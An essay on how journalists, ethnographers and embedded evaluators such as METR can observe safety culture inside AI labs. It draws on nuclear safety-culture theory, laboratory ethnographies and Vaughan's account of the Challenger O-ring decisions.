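# What embedded journalism and ethnography can reveal about safety culture in AI labs

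## Safety culture and the outsiders who try to observe it

Safety culture is the set of shared habits and assumptions that determine how an organisation handles danger, especially when safety takes time or money. It is hard for outsiders to see in AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Staff decide in private which tests a new model must pass, what to do about a worrying result shortly before a launch, and whose objection can stop the launch. The public mostly learns of these decisions from outsiders the lab has admitted or from former staff.

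In 2021, after leaving Facebook, now Meta, Frances Haugen testified that the company systematically ignored its own researchers' finding that Instagram's algorithms harmed the mental health of teenage girls, as Kroll, Smart and colleagues recount in *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026). Staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, instead entered a company by invitation. In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began to give a METR team access like that of its own employees. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Those reasons are fair, but Anthropic decides what information they cover.

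Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders miss too much if they test only the finished model, because many risks depend as heavily on a lab's procedures and norms as on the model. For example, it matters whether monitoring covers every place where the model runs and how staff respond when the model behaves badly. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it was moving into embedded evaluation, but the point is still hard to dispute, since testing a model can't show whether anyone reads the monitoring alerts.

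### Where the term comes from

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), a panel of experts that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident. The accident illustrates the idea. Kroll and colleagues write that the plant put off a planned safety test for many hours so that its output could help nearby factories meet their end-of-quarter quotas, and that the delay created a hazard the late shift did not recognise.

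INSAG used the term again in 1988, still without explaining how to tell a good safety culture from a bad one. It tried to fill that gap in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), known as INSAG-4, which defines safety culture as the characteristics and attitudes in organisations and individuals that ensure nuclear plant safety issues receive "as an overriding priority" the attention "warranted by their significance". Little in this definition is specific to reactors, and by 2016 the IAEA had dropped "nuclear plant" from the wording, as the glossary entry in ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019) shows.

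INSAG acknowledged that attitudes are intangible, but said they leave "tangible manifestations" that an assessor can use to test what lies underneath. Some of the suggested signs are numbers, such as the backlog of work orders or the time that safety systems spend out of service. Others require conversation, such as whether people follow the procedure when a quicker method is available, whether they stop and think when something unforeseen happens, and how managers talk to staff who are worried that a safety check is delaying a restart. The panel also expected that a plant's pay would not reward output alone.

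INSAG foresaw that operators would all respond to this by insisting, "But this is what we do already". It added that good practices are not enough if people carry them out mechanically. That is hard for an outside observer to check, because a thoughtful review can leave the same paperwork as one that someone merely signed.

Safety climate is distinct from safety culture and is the older term. It refers to what staff say in surveys about safety at work. According to *The Relationship Between Safety Climate and Performance in Intensive Care Units*, the term first appeared in a study of Israeli manufacturing by the psychologist Dov Zohar. Payne, Bergman and colleagues (2018) define climate as employees' shared perceptions of safety policies, procedures and practices. They distinguish it from culture by how researchers study each, using observation and interviews for culture and questionnaires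 for climate. Researchers still dispute how the two relate, but treating climate as the measurable surface of culture is workable. A survey can cover a whole company in a week and be repeated a year later, which no fieldworker can do, but it picks up only what people know about their own habits and are willing to write down.

### Artefacts, espoused values and assumptions

Edgar Schein, an organisational psychologist at MIT, gave the standard account of what lies below the surface of an organisation's culture. *Organizational Culture and Leadership* (Schein, 2010) sorts culture into three layers by how visible each is to an observer.

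Artefacts are whatever a newcomer can see and hear, such as the offices, the organisation chart, the rituals and the way people address their boss. Kroll and colleagues give an example from Meta, which now builds AI models. Its chief operating officer named her personal conference room "Only Good News", which they take as a sign of a culture that put revenue and growth ahead of problems with the products. Schein wrote that artefacts are easy to observe but very hard to decipher, and that an observer who reasons from them alone tends to project his or her own reactions onto them. Egyptians and Mayans both built pyramids as tombs, for example, but the Mayans also used theirs as temples. The name of the conference room could be a joke, but Kroll and colleagues' interpretation is plausible because of testimony from Haugen, who had worked at Meta.

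Espoused values are what an organisation says it cares about. AI labs set theirs out in published safety frameworks, which describe how they intend to manage severe risks. In its framework, Meta commits to "releasing [models] responsibly". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the frameworks of twelve companies. It gave Meta 10% for leadership commitment, because the text does not specify the risks or how the company will manage them, and gave Anthropic 50%. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or lower on risk culture. These grades assess only the documents, and a lab's staff could be more or less careful than its framework suggests.

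Practised values are the ones an organisation's decisions show it cares about. Schein's example of a gap between stated and practised values is Hewlett-Packard, which promoted consensus and teamwork while engineers in its computer division learned that they had to be competitive and political to get ahead. An observer can check for a similar gap in an AI lab by comparing its safety framework with its record of launches, especially any launch that the framework should have delayed.

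Underlying assumptions are beliefs that members take so much for granted that anyone who questions them seems foreign or "crazy". They start as somebody's proposal, which works several times until people forget that it was ever open to debate. For AI labs, Kroll and colleagues point to framing the work as an "AI race" and treating benchmark scores as if they were safety. They draw these examples from research on past disasters and the technology industry, not from fieldwork inside the labs, so both are candidates that researchers would have to check lab by lab. Using Schein's distinction, a researcher could check whether staff still argue about whether to race, which would make racing a value, or find the question silly, which would make it an assumption.

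On a short visit, an observer can see an organisation's artefacts and, through interviews, learn its espoused values. In 2010, Schein thought that the meaning of artefacts gradually becomes clear to an observer who lives in the group for long enough. But Schein (2014) wrote in *National and Occupational Culture Factors in Safety Culture*, a paper for an IAEA meeting, that even an ethnographer who has spent a long while in an organisation will need to ask groups why they do certain things. He described how a colleague, Steve Simon, brings workers together and asks them what the important rules in their job are, whether it is ever all right to break them and, if so, why. The answers to the last question expose the layer beneath the espoused values. In New York, for example, electricity workers had stopped wearing safety glasses in manholes on a hot day because the lenses steamed up and they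 could not see.

A visitor could ask an AI team in an hour whether it is ever all right to launch before the safety tests are finished, but the lab would have to let the visitor meet the team, preferably without its managers. Schein also thought that executives, engineers and front-line operators each hold their own assumptions about safety, and he doubted that one set could describe a whole organisation. A visitor who has talked only to the chief executive and the head of safety has heard only senior management's view.

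### Why a list of safety measures is weak evidence

Kroll and colleagues warn in *Unsafe at any AUC* that a safety culture is "not an instrument to be deployed". They borrow the point from Susan Silbey, who observed that engineers talk about culture as if it were an operating system a company could install. They argue that culture makes certain actions possible and legitimate but does not carry them out. For example, it may allow a junior pilot to override a senior one, but whether the override holds depends on whether the airline has already decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a catastrophe.

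This is in tension with INSAG-4, in which safety culture "flows down" from what senior managers do and much of the text lists arrangements for managers to put in place. INSAG's own remark about mechanical practice narrows the disagreement, but it still affects what an observer should record. A company can set up a safety committee, a reporting hotline and an official in-house critic in a month. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which an appointed devil's advocate had little effect when the dissent was not authentic or colleagues took it for a procedural exercise. An observer can learn more from an objection that delayed a release, and from what happened afterwards to the person who raised it, than from the existence of such arrangements. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets auditors the similar task of judging whether a lab's culture leads people to look for hidden faults before they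 cause incidents, and not just whether the policies exist. That is difficult where staff no longer notice or report warning signs because they have come to accept them as normal while nothing has gone wrong, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance.

### Reporters, ethnographers and embedded evaluators

Three kinds of outsider try to observe a lab's safety culture up close. Reporters look for a story. Ethnographers watch people at work over long periods, take field notes, and combine these with interviews and documents. Embedded evaluators are outside specialists who work inside a lab with some of the access its staff have and publish an assessment. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes this role broadly, with evaluators able to observe models during training, follow decisions about how to build and release them, talk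 directly to employees, and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments.

| | Reporter | Ethnographer | Embedded evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical length of stay | Hours to weeks, sometimes over repeated visits | Months to years | Ongoing in principle; the practice dates from 2026 |
| Training | Interviewing, checking claims against other sources | Social science, especially observation and field notes | Machine learning and the testing of models |
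| Who pays | News outlet or book publisher | University or research funder | The lab itself, or donors |
| Who controls publication | Editor, within any ground rules agreed with the lab | Researcher, within promises of confidentiality | Evaluator, subject to the lab's right to redact |

The lengths of stay for reporters and ethnographers are customary ranges with many exceptions. The evaluators' training matters more. They get further inside than most reporters will, but Anthropic looks for expertise in assessing the capabilities of advanced models, a different skill from noticing which questions a team has stopped asking.

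Their funding is unsettled as well. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and acknowledged when announcing the deal that pooled or government money would be better, as Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Non-profit evaluators rely on donors. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Transluce, another non-profit, discloses in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. These donations were unrestricted, and Transluce refuses money that would give a funder editorial control, but the donors work at two of the companies it might have to criticise.

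### What an access agreement settles

Each of these observers enters on the strength of an access agreement, meaning the terms, written or not, on which the host lets an outsider in. A complete one answers at least these questions:

- Which offices, meetings and computer systems may the observer enter? Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace, company equipment and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).
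- How long does the access last, and who can end it?
- Whom may the observer talk to, and does a manager or press officer sit in?
- Which documents may the observer read, and may he or she ask for others?
- Who sees the draft, and what can the host take out? Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, as Boero noted in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it kept a redaction right, which lets it require the removal of certain sensitive findings before publication.
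- Who pays, and does the published report disclose that and the other terms?

Custom settles some of this for reporters, and university ethics rules settle some of it for ethnographers, but embedded evaluators have neither. Anthropic conceded in September 2026 that no standards yet existed for what they should see or how they should report it. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR had described its earlier work with Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots and called for formal arrangements and access commitments. Disclosing the terms takes little effort and helps readers a good deal. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), for example, lists the non-public evidence that the evaluators drew on, including five passages missing from the public version of Anthropic's report, along with the company's answers to more than two dozen questions.

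### Capture and selective exposure

Access can mislead in two ways that people often confuse. Capture occurs when an observer or inspector drifts towards the interests or outlook of those observed. Selective exposure occurs when the host chooses what the observer sees, which makes the sample unrepresentative even if nobody lies.

When METR (2025) reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports, its non-public evidence consisted of existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. METR chose the questions, but all of this evidence came from Anthropic or its staff. Reviewers with no friends in the industry and no wish to work there would have had the same documents. If Anthropic had left out an embarrassing one, their independence would not have revealed it.

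Full access to Anthropic's files would end selective exposure, but reviewers would still bring their own loyalties to the reading. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it works from a shared research centre which also hosts lab staff. Gyges concludes that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the rules for financial auditors, and adds that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) makes the same criticism of the whole field. He traces how staff move between labs, charities and evaluators, and how money from investors in AI companies reaches the evaluators through charities. He applies METR's own test for conflicts of interest, whether a reasonable outsider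 who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less.

Both critics document ties that are grounds for suspicion, but neither those ties nor the route by which the evidence reached METR proves that any finding was wrong. The two problems need different remedies. Replacing the reviewers may cure capture, but the host would still select the documents. Giving reviewers desks in the building and access to internal systems weakens the host's control over what they see, but they would also spend months socializing with the people under review, which could create new ties.

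## Ethnographers inside laboratories and technology companies

Ethnographers have worked inside other people's organisations for decades, so they know the problems of capture and selective exposure well. Anthropologists developed ethnography to study distant societies, and in the 1970s a few researchers began using it to study scientists. It suits the study of safety culture because people's practised values and unspoken assumptions show in their everyday work, often in small decisions they wouldn't think to mention to a visitor.

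The classic ethnography of a laboratory is *Laboratory Life* (1979), by the French philosopher Bruno Latour and the English sociologist Steve Woolgar. Latour spent 21 months, from October 1975 to August 1977, in a laboratory at the Salk Institute in California, where Roger Guillemin's group studied hormones and the brain. By his own later account, he knew no science when he arrived and spoke English very poorly.

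### How the method works

A researcher first needs someone inside the organization to grant access. Latour and Woolgar write that the generosity of one senior member of the institute mainly decided which laboratory they studied. Latour got an office, free access to most discussions and to all the laboratory's papers and archives, and a part-time job as a technician. The terms were excellent, but they meant the laboratory had in effect selected itself. The Salk Institute also paid for part of the fieldwork through a special grant, and two outside fellowships contributed as well. Objections to METR's ties with the AI industry would also apply to that grant.

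Once inside, the ethnographer records events as they happen. Latour told the group that he was taking notes on everything. In one extract, timed to within a few seconds, a scientist called John shouts from his office to ask whether any clinical group has reported a certain substance in tumour cells. His colleague Spencer shouts back that some conference abstracts presented it as a well-known fact. John asks what the evidence was, and Spencer admits that he is not sure anyone tested for it directly. John suggests trying it in Monday's assay. Most of the surrounding notes concern solvents, deadlines and the price of a device, which the ethnographer also writes down because nobody can tell on the day which exchange will matter. Notes made at the time also preserve doubts that people may forget once they know the outcome.

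Over months, the researcher can follow a single claim or decision from start to finish. Latour collected drafts of articles, letters, memoranda and data sheets, and one chapter of the book traces how scientists came to agree on the chemical identity of a hormone, TRF. In Latour and Woolgar's account, a statement is at first qualified by who proposed it and on what evidence, and it becomes a fact when colleagues repeat it without those qualifications. The published paper leaves out the shouted questions and the bargaining over what counts as evidence, and scientists later describe the episode as logical reasoning. A worrying result from a safety test in an AI lab could change in the same way, from a message full of caveats to one confident sentence in a public report. An ethnographer who had kept the drafts could say who removed a caveat and when.

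The researcher then compares what people say with what they do. This is hard because one remark can support opposite readings. Latour and Woolgar discuss the astronomer Fred Hoyle's remark that a Cambridge group reported the first pulsar in February 1968 although it seemed to have made the discovery by the previous September. Hoyle could have been complaining about secrecy or admiring the group's discretion. Readers who know of his quarrel with the group will hear a complaint, but that conclusion depends on how they interpret other remarks. If an AI researcher tells a visitor that the team "moved incredibly fast" on a launch, the visitor has to interpret the remark with much less context.

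Observers who stay long enough start to see things as their hosts do, which anthropologists call "going native" and which resembles capture. Latour and Woolgar tried to resist it by treating the scientists' concepts as something to explain, and by describing the laboratory as a newcomer would see it. They discuss Jocelyn Bell, the student who discovered pulsars after noticing a recurring "bit of scruff" in her recordings. They argue that the discovery would have taken much longer if her training had taught her that such a signal was impossible. A newcomer to an AI lab might likewise notice a warning that everyone else has learned to ignore, but would also waste a lot of time on meaningless oddities.

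Finally, the researcher leaves and decides what to publish. Latour discussed early drafts with members of the laboratory and held seminars where they met visiting sociologists and philosophers. He and Woolgar changed most of the names and used only anecdotes they judged "unlikely to cause social or political repercussions". That rule does little harm to a book about how scientists establish facts, but it would remove much of the best evidence from a study of safety culture, since the events that reveal most about how a company handles danger are often those that could get someone sacked. Jonas Salk, the institute's founder, praised the book in his introduction for containing no gossip or embarrassing stories. He also remarked, as a compliment, that contact with biologists had transformed Latour's way of thinking.

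### Whether one laboratory can stand for others

Latour watched only Guillemin's group at the Salk Institute, yet scholars often cite *Laboratory Life* as an account of science in general. In *Forty Years after Laboratory Life*, Havstad (2020) objected that nobody had established whether the book's results applied anywhere else, and tried to replicate the study. Havstad observed a gene expression laboratory, also at Salk, almost every week for about two years and recorded 21 interviews. Guillemin had won a Nobel Prize two months after Latour left, and Havstad reasoned that a laboratory pursuing the prize differs from one whose head already has it, so the replication used a group at roughly the stage Guillemin's had reached in the 1970s.

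The new observations matched the old ones to a degree Havstad calls remarkable. This supports the method, since two observers more than three decades apart could easily have produced unrelated accounts. But both laboratories were prestigious molecular biology labs on the same campus. Readers would similarly learn little about other AI companies from an ethnography of one AI lab until someone had repeated it elsewhere, and perhaps not much about the same lab after its staff had grown tenfold.

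### Work that builders of AI did not count as work

From 1986, the anthropologist Diana Forsythe did ethnographic fieldwork in several American laboratories that built expert systems, then the best-known commercial form of AI. These programs were meant to reproduce a specialist's judgement by encoding the specialist's knowledge as rules.

In *The Construction of Work in Artificial Intelligence* (1993), Forsythe compared what these people told her about their work with what she saw them do. They described solving problems, writing code and building systems, but she saw them spend much of the day in meetings, answering email, looking after the computers, recruiting and raising money. They left these tasks out because they did not regard them as real work, not because they were hiding anything. An interviewer who had never sat in the laboratory would have had no reason to doubt their account.

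Forsythe found the same blind spot in the programs. To fill an expert system with knowledge, its builders usually interviewed an expert and rarely watched that person work. They treated the expert's description of his or her reasoning as an adequate record. The program therefore lacked what the expert did without thinking or knew only because of colleagues. Forsythe thought this helped explain why such systems broke down in real use.

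Much safety work resembles the tasks that Forsythe's subjects forgot to mention. Someone has to read transcripts of a model's behaviour, fix a broken alert or chase a colleague who has not signed off a test. If an AI lab's staff do not count these tasks as work, they will not mention them in an interview, and they may drop them first when a deadline approaches. An observer could check whether this happens by watching who does these tasks in the week before a launch.

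### Openness as a means of control

Gideon Kunda spent about a year in the engineering division of a large American computer company, which he called "Tech", for *Engineering Culture* (1992). Tech was famous for being informal and open. Its managers talked constantly about "the culture", taught it to new staff in workshops, employed an in-house expert on it, and summed it up in slogans such as "do what's right". Kunda argued that this was a form of control that relied less on rules and supervision than on shaping how engineers thought and felt about the company, so that they would want to work extremely hard.

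Many of the engineers saw through this culture. They made fun of the slogans and spoke frankly about burnout, but Kunda found that their joking didn't make them harder to control. Managers tolerated it and could cite it as proof of Tech's openness, and the engineers who mocked the culture kept working the long hours Tech expected. Tech also circulated what journalists and academics had written about its culture to promote the idea that the company was special.

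Staff at an AI lab may speak fluently to visitors about commercial pressure, the dangers of racing competitors and the chance that their own product will cause a catastrophe. But people can see a problem clearly without dealing with it, as Kunda's engineers did. If staff would talk this way whether or not their employer acts on what they say, hearing them should barely change a visitor's opinion of the lab's safety culture.

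The hour is better spent asking when criticism last changed something, such as a launch date or a budget, and then asking someone else about the same event. However, Kunda studied a single company, whose staff risked exhaustion rather than disaster. He shows only that candour poses little risk to a company that already has a place for it, not that self-criticism is a bad sign. A lab where nobody would voice a doubt to a visitor would be more worrying.

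### A failing score that stopped disappointing people

*Trust in Data Science* (Passi and Jackson, 2018) is closer to present-day AI. Samir Passi got access by applying for a job at a multi-billion-dollar American e-commerce and media company (called DeepNetwork in the paper). He passed the technical interviews and worked there as a data scientist from June to November 2017. He told everyone he met that he was also doing research. The fieldwork produced more than 50 interviews, 400 pages of notes and 100 photographs.

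The access agreement was unusually explicit. Staff could refuse to take part, or accept observation but decline an interview. The researchers agreed not to copy the company's datasets or proprietary code. Only the researchers would analyse the data, but DeepNetwork could decide which data they collected, so it could still have caused selective exposure by putting awkward material off limits. Passi and Jackson report that staff and managers were open in practice, and only two people refused to let them record an interview.

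Passi's job affected what people told him. The data scientists soon treated him as one of their own, which helped him follow technical arguments but made it awkward to ask basic questions, because they would reply that surely he knew that already. Business staff became polite, telling him that his team had done its best and that the problem might be on their own side. He had to assure them that he would not pass on their criticism. Latour's ignorance had spared him some of these difficulties, but Latour could not have led two of the company's data projects, as Passi did.

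One project that Passi observed shows how a standard can shift even when everyone behaves reasonably. Two data scientists had built models to predict which customers of a DeepNetwork subsidiary would cancel their subscriptions. About 30% of the customers flagged by the better model went on to cancel, compared with about 20% for the other model. The director of data science was disappointed, and an analyst at the subsidiary had hoped for 80% or 90%.

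The scores did not improve, but the team's disappointment faded. Team members argued that human behaviour is very hard to predict, that business people misread accuracy figures anyway, and that a few correct predictions were better than none. They stopped labelling customers as likely or unlikely to leave and instead ranked them by estimated risk. The director said openly that this played down the 30%. When the team presented its results, the subsidiary's analysts called them useful within minutes, because the most important factors in the models matched their own intuition. One factor the analysts had expected was missing from the top of the list. The project manager did not treat this as a flaw in the models, and replied that the business might already be handling that factor so well that it no longer predicted cancellations.

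Nobody was being dishonest, and the ranked list may well have been a better product. The change was harmless, but it resembles the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually come to accept a warning sign. Suppose an AI model does badly on a safety test. Its developers may fix the model, or they may decide over several weeks that the test measures the wrong thing, which is sometimes true. A visitor who attended only the last meeting would hear a sensible case for launching and might never learn that the standard had been different a month before.

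### Ethics staff with goodwill and little authority

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues had to work from outside the companies. They spent about 40 hours at public talks, conferences and webinars in 2022 and contacted more than 150 people. They interviewed 25, mostly current or former ethics workers at technology companies, for 30 to 70 minutes each. Many of the others declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. Four of the 25 would not let the researchers record them.

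The interviewees mostly described their colleagues in product teams as agreeable and willing to help. Launches still came first, because product managers controlled the time and money, and ethics reviewers without the authority to demand changes had to rely on persuasion. Teams often asked for a review only after they had trained a model, when changing course would delay its release. One interviewee very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with engineers and instead offered to help them make a better product.

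Numerical targets made persuasion harder. A former intern at a company that depended on keeping users engaged said his team had to show that slowing harmful activity would lose the company less money than not slowing it. He never saw anyone prove this. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships that persuasion depended on, and the intern's team had three bosses in three months. Another interviewee had started his company's AI ethics work but left because he expected to discover a serious problem just before a launch and have no protection if he spoke up.

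Ali and colleagues call this separation of official policy from practice and outcomes "decoupling". Their most telling interview was with a director who did not work on ethics. He said he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team and that ethical problems rarely surfaced at the company because it was well managed. Academics had publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

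Interviews with twenty-five people who agreed to talk cannot show how often ethics staff won an argument. People with grievances may be overrepresented because they were readier to accept, or underrepresented because those under the strictest agreements could not take part. One of the four authors also worked at Google Research. The interviews do add to Kunda's account, though. A company can be full of people who sincerely support ethical work and still give those doing it no power to stop a launch, so an observer should find out who has that power before being reassured by how friendly the staff are.

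### The community that many safety researchers come from

Staff also bring assumptions into an AI lab from outside the company. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Ahmed and colleagues (2024), examines four ways the wider community concerned with catastrophic risks from AI forms and spreads its ideas: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. They conclude that people drawn to effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources), longtermism (the view that the far future matters greatly) and the study of human extinction have merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Its members work in technology companies, universities and policy organisations.

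This matters for embedded evaluation because a lab's staff and its outside evaluators may come from the same community. They could already agree on which dangers deserve attention and which are a distraction. The underlying assumptions Schein describes would then be hard for either side to see, even if the evaluators had no financial conflict of interest and could read every document. An ethnographer from a different background might notice these assumptions sooner, but might also dismiss concerns that are technically sound.

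The study does not show what happens at work inside a lab. Online forums and prize competitions show how a community recruits and argues, but people who share a forum can still disagree bitterly about whether to launch a model. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy advertised a talk by Shazeda Ahmed and several Princeton colleagues on their unfinished research into the culture of AI safety and the everyday working practices of people in AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems behave as intended. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined one such practice in published work and found that none of ten alignment papers cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main claim. The sample is tiny and one person did all the coding, but the result is consistent with a field that mostly checks its own work.

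### What has changed since these studies

Passi left DeepNetwork five years before ChatGPT appeared, and Ali and colleagues did their fieldwork mainly before the rush of investment that followed, so their findings describe the recent past. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025 on people who work on AI in industry, and found real changes over that time.

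In the early studies, testing a system for unfairness usually depended on a determined individual or followed a public scandal. Many developers did not think the subject concerned them. Studies published since 2023 describe specialist jobs, established testing procedures and routine record-keeping. At some companies, good documentation now counts towards a person's performance targets, which addresses part of the complaint that Ali and colleagues heard about metrics. One researcher interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023, and they thought companies had begun to take AI ethics more seriously.

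Deng and colleagues also found that old problems persist. Staff who know that responsible AI matters do not always put it first in their daily work, and some worry that documentation will become a box-ticking exercise. The good news warrants some caution because it comes largely from what staff say, and people can sincerely misdescribe their work, as Forsythe's subjects would have done in an interview. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and 28 used surveys, while only three used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher watches people at work and questions them as they go.

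### How little fieldwork covers frontier labs

Most of the studies in that review concern older kinds of machine learning, such as systems that score loan applications, rather than the large generative models that frontier labs build. Deng and colleagues therefore call for research inside labs "such as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, and Google DeepMind", where they suspect that high stakes and rapid development may produce problems that established technology companies don't have. They recommend long-term and ethnographic studies, but name access as a significant obstacle. Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, so even people with good industry connections consider access difficult to get.

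Few AI safety papers study people. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025 by their titles and abstracts. About 1% of the 2,182 safety papers studied people, compared with about 10% of ethics papers. That 1% covers research on any human participants, including ordinary users, so the share that studied lab staff must be smaller. The count leaves out journals and books, where sociologists and anthropologists are more likely to publish.

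*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) examines why such work is rare, using a survey of 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviews with 17. Respondents generally thought that research with human participants was valuable, but lacked the time, money and access to do it. Technical researchers tended to value it less than other respondents did. The questions were mainly about how AI affects people. Studying the people who build AI adds another difficulty, because their employer also has to agree.

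No one appears to have published a long independent ethnography of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta's AI division or xAI. Other writing fills part of the gap. The labs publish accounts of themselves, including OpenAI's *Research Acceleration: The View Inside OpenAI* and an Anthropic Institute publication on measuring the pace of development inside frontier labs, both of which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists among its sources. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) analyses how OpenAI used words such as "ethics" and "safety" in its public writing from December 2015 to July 2025. This works well for studying espoused values, but it cannot show whether anyone at OpenAI acted on them. Reporters have written magazine profiles of the labs, and METR's staff now work inside Anthropic, but neither group set out to do ethnography.

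Technology companies have also long employed their own ethnographers, usually to learn about customers. These ethnographers have easy access, but Crooked Timber's *Observers Observed* (2023) warns that such teams may have no say over what a company launches, and that the company can use them to rubber-stamp its products. An in-house ethnographer who found something alarming would also need the employer's permission to publish it.

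Ethnography's slowness is another obstacle. *Laboratory Life* appeared two years after Latour left the Salk Institute, and *Trust in Data Science* a year after Passi left DeepNetwork. By the time a comparable book about an AI lab came out, the lab would have replaced the models it described several times and probably reorganised the teams. Readers would learn little from it about whether the latest model is safe, but they could still learn a lot about how the lab treats bad news, if such habits outlast the models.

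Researchers can do this kind of work where AI is already changing how people make judgements. Data & Society's *The Craft of Science with AI* (2026) describes an ethnographic project in which a researcher is following scientists who use AI through lab meetings, draft papers and troubleshooting sessions, including often unpublished arguments about whether a result is valid. Frontier labs hold similar meetings about whether a model is safe to release. They have more secrets to protect than most university scientists do, but secrecy alone cannot explain the lack of fieldwork, since ethnographers have worked at nuclear power stations and among nuclear weapons designers.

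## What fieldwork found in hazardous organisations

Much of what researchers know about dangerous organisations comes from studying accidents. This is a problem for anyone hoping to judge an AI lab in advance, because an explanation that fits a disaster afterwards may not have helped anyone predict it. NASA is the best test of whether outsiders can spot problems beforehand, because outside reviewers examined its safety arrangements several times between the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 and that of Columbia in 2003. Each shuttle had seven astronauts aboard.

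### Diane Vaughan and the Challenger launch

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, and hot gas escaped. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had argued against launching in such cold weather. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident concluded that those who made the final decision did not know that the engineers still opposed the launch or that the joint had a recent history of trouble.

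The prevailing press account of the Challenger disaster was that managers had knowingly broken the rules and risked the crew's lives to stay on schedule. The sociologist Diane Vaughan believed it at first. Vaughan (2004) recalled in *Theorizing disaster* that she was looking for a case of organisational misconduct for a book and expected Challenger to fill a chapter. The work took her almost a decade and became a separate 500-page book, *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996).

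She studied NASA through its records rather than from inside, a method she calls historical ethnography. She drew on more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents, about 9,000 pages of interviews by government investigators, and transcripts and videos of the public hearings. These records were available only because seven people had died and the president had given investigators the power to demand them. She also interviewed many of the people involved, but waited until 1992 to interview the five key NASA managers, when she knew enough to ask questions that the commission had not.

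In the thirteenth month, Vaughan examined the three most controversial alleged rule violations and found that all three complied with NASA's rules. For example, NASA had placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters in 1985 and then waived it before every flight. At NASA, a constraint meant that a problem needed extra review before each launch, and a waiver was the signed record of that review. The commissioners had taken the waivers to mean that managers ignored a ban on flying.

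### How NASA came to accept damaged O-rings

Each booster joint had a primary O-ring and a backup, and the designers expected hot gas to touch neither. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced what happened as evidence contradicted that expectation.

| Date | What engineers found | How NASA and Thiokol responded |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Under pressure, the joint opened slightly when it should have closed | Thiokol did not expect serious problems; the NASA engineer Leon Ray recommended a redesign |
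| November 1981 | On the second shuttle flight, gas eroded a primary O-ring by 0.053 inches | Nobody raised it at the top-level review before the next flight |
| December 1982 | Tests showed that the secondary O-ring might not work as a backup | NASA reclassified the joint, then waived its requirement for a backup |
| February 1984 | Two primary O-rings eroded on one flight | Thiokol calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches and showed that a ring could still seal after losing 0.095 |
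| January 1985 | After the coldest launch yet, at 53°F, soot had passed primary O-rings and heat had affected a secondary one | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but is acceptable" |
| June 1985 | A primary O-ring from an April flight had eroded by 0.171 inches and had never sealed | NASA imposed the launch constraint and waived it for each later flight |
| January 1986 | A Thiokol team was still looking for a solution | Five days before the launch, NASA's tracking system listed the problem as closed, which managers later called a mistake |

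The 1984 calculation shows how each acceptance of damage made the next one easier. Any erosion had once been a sign that the design was not working. Now the engineers predicted erosion below 0.090 inches, so finding it seemed to confirm that they understood the joint. The safety margin was only about 5%. When one ring eroded by almost twice the supposed maximum, managers decided that it had been faulty from the start and that a higher-pressure leak test would catch such rings in future.

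But the leak test was causing damage by blowing holes in the putty that protected the O-rings, which let hot gas through. As NASA raised the test pressure on the nozzle joints, the share of flights with damage at those joints rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88%. Engineers at both organisations knew about the connection but accepted it because they wanted to be sure the rings sealed.

Vaughan found the same sequence before many shuttle launches. Engineers noticed a possible danger, officially acknowledged it, analysed it and declared the risk acceptable, and the shuttle flew. Its safe return then became evidence for the next decision. She called this the normalisation of deviance. The engineers who later opposed the Challenger launch had themselves written the analyses that found damage on earlier flights acceptable, so managers had not needed to overrule them to keep flying.

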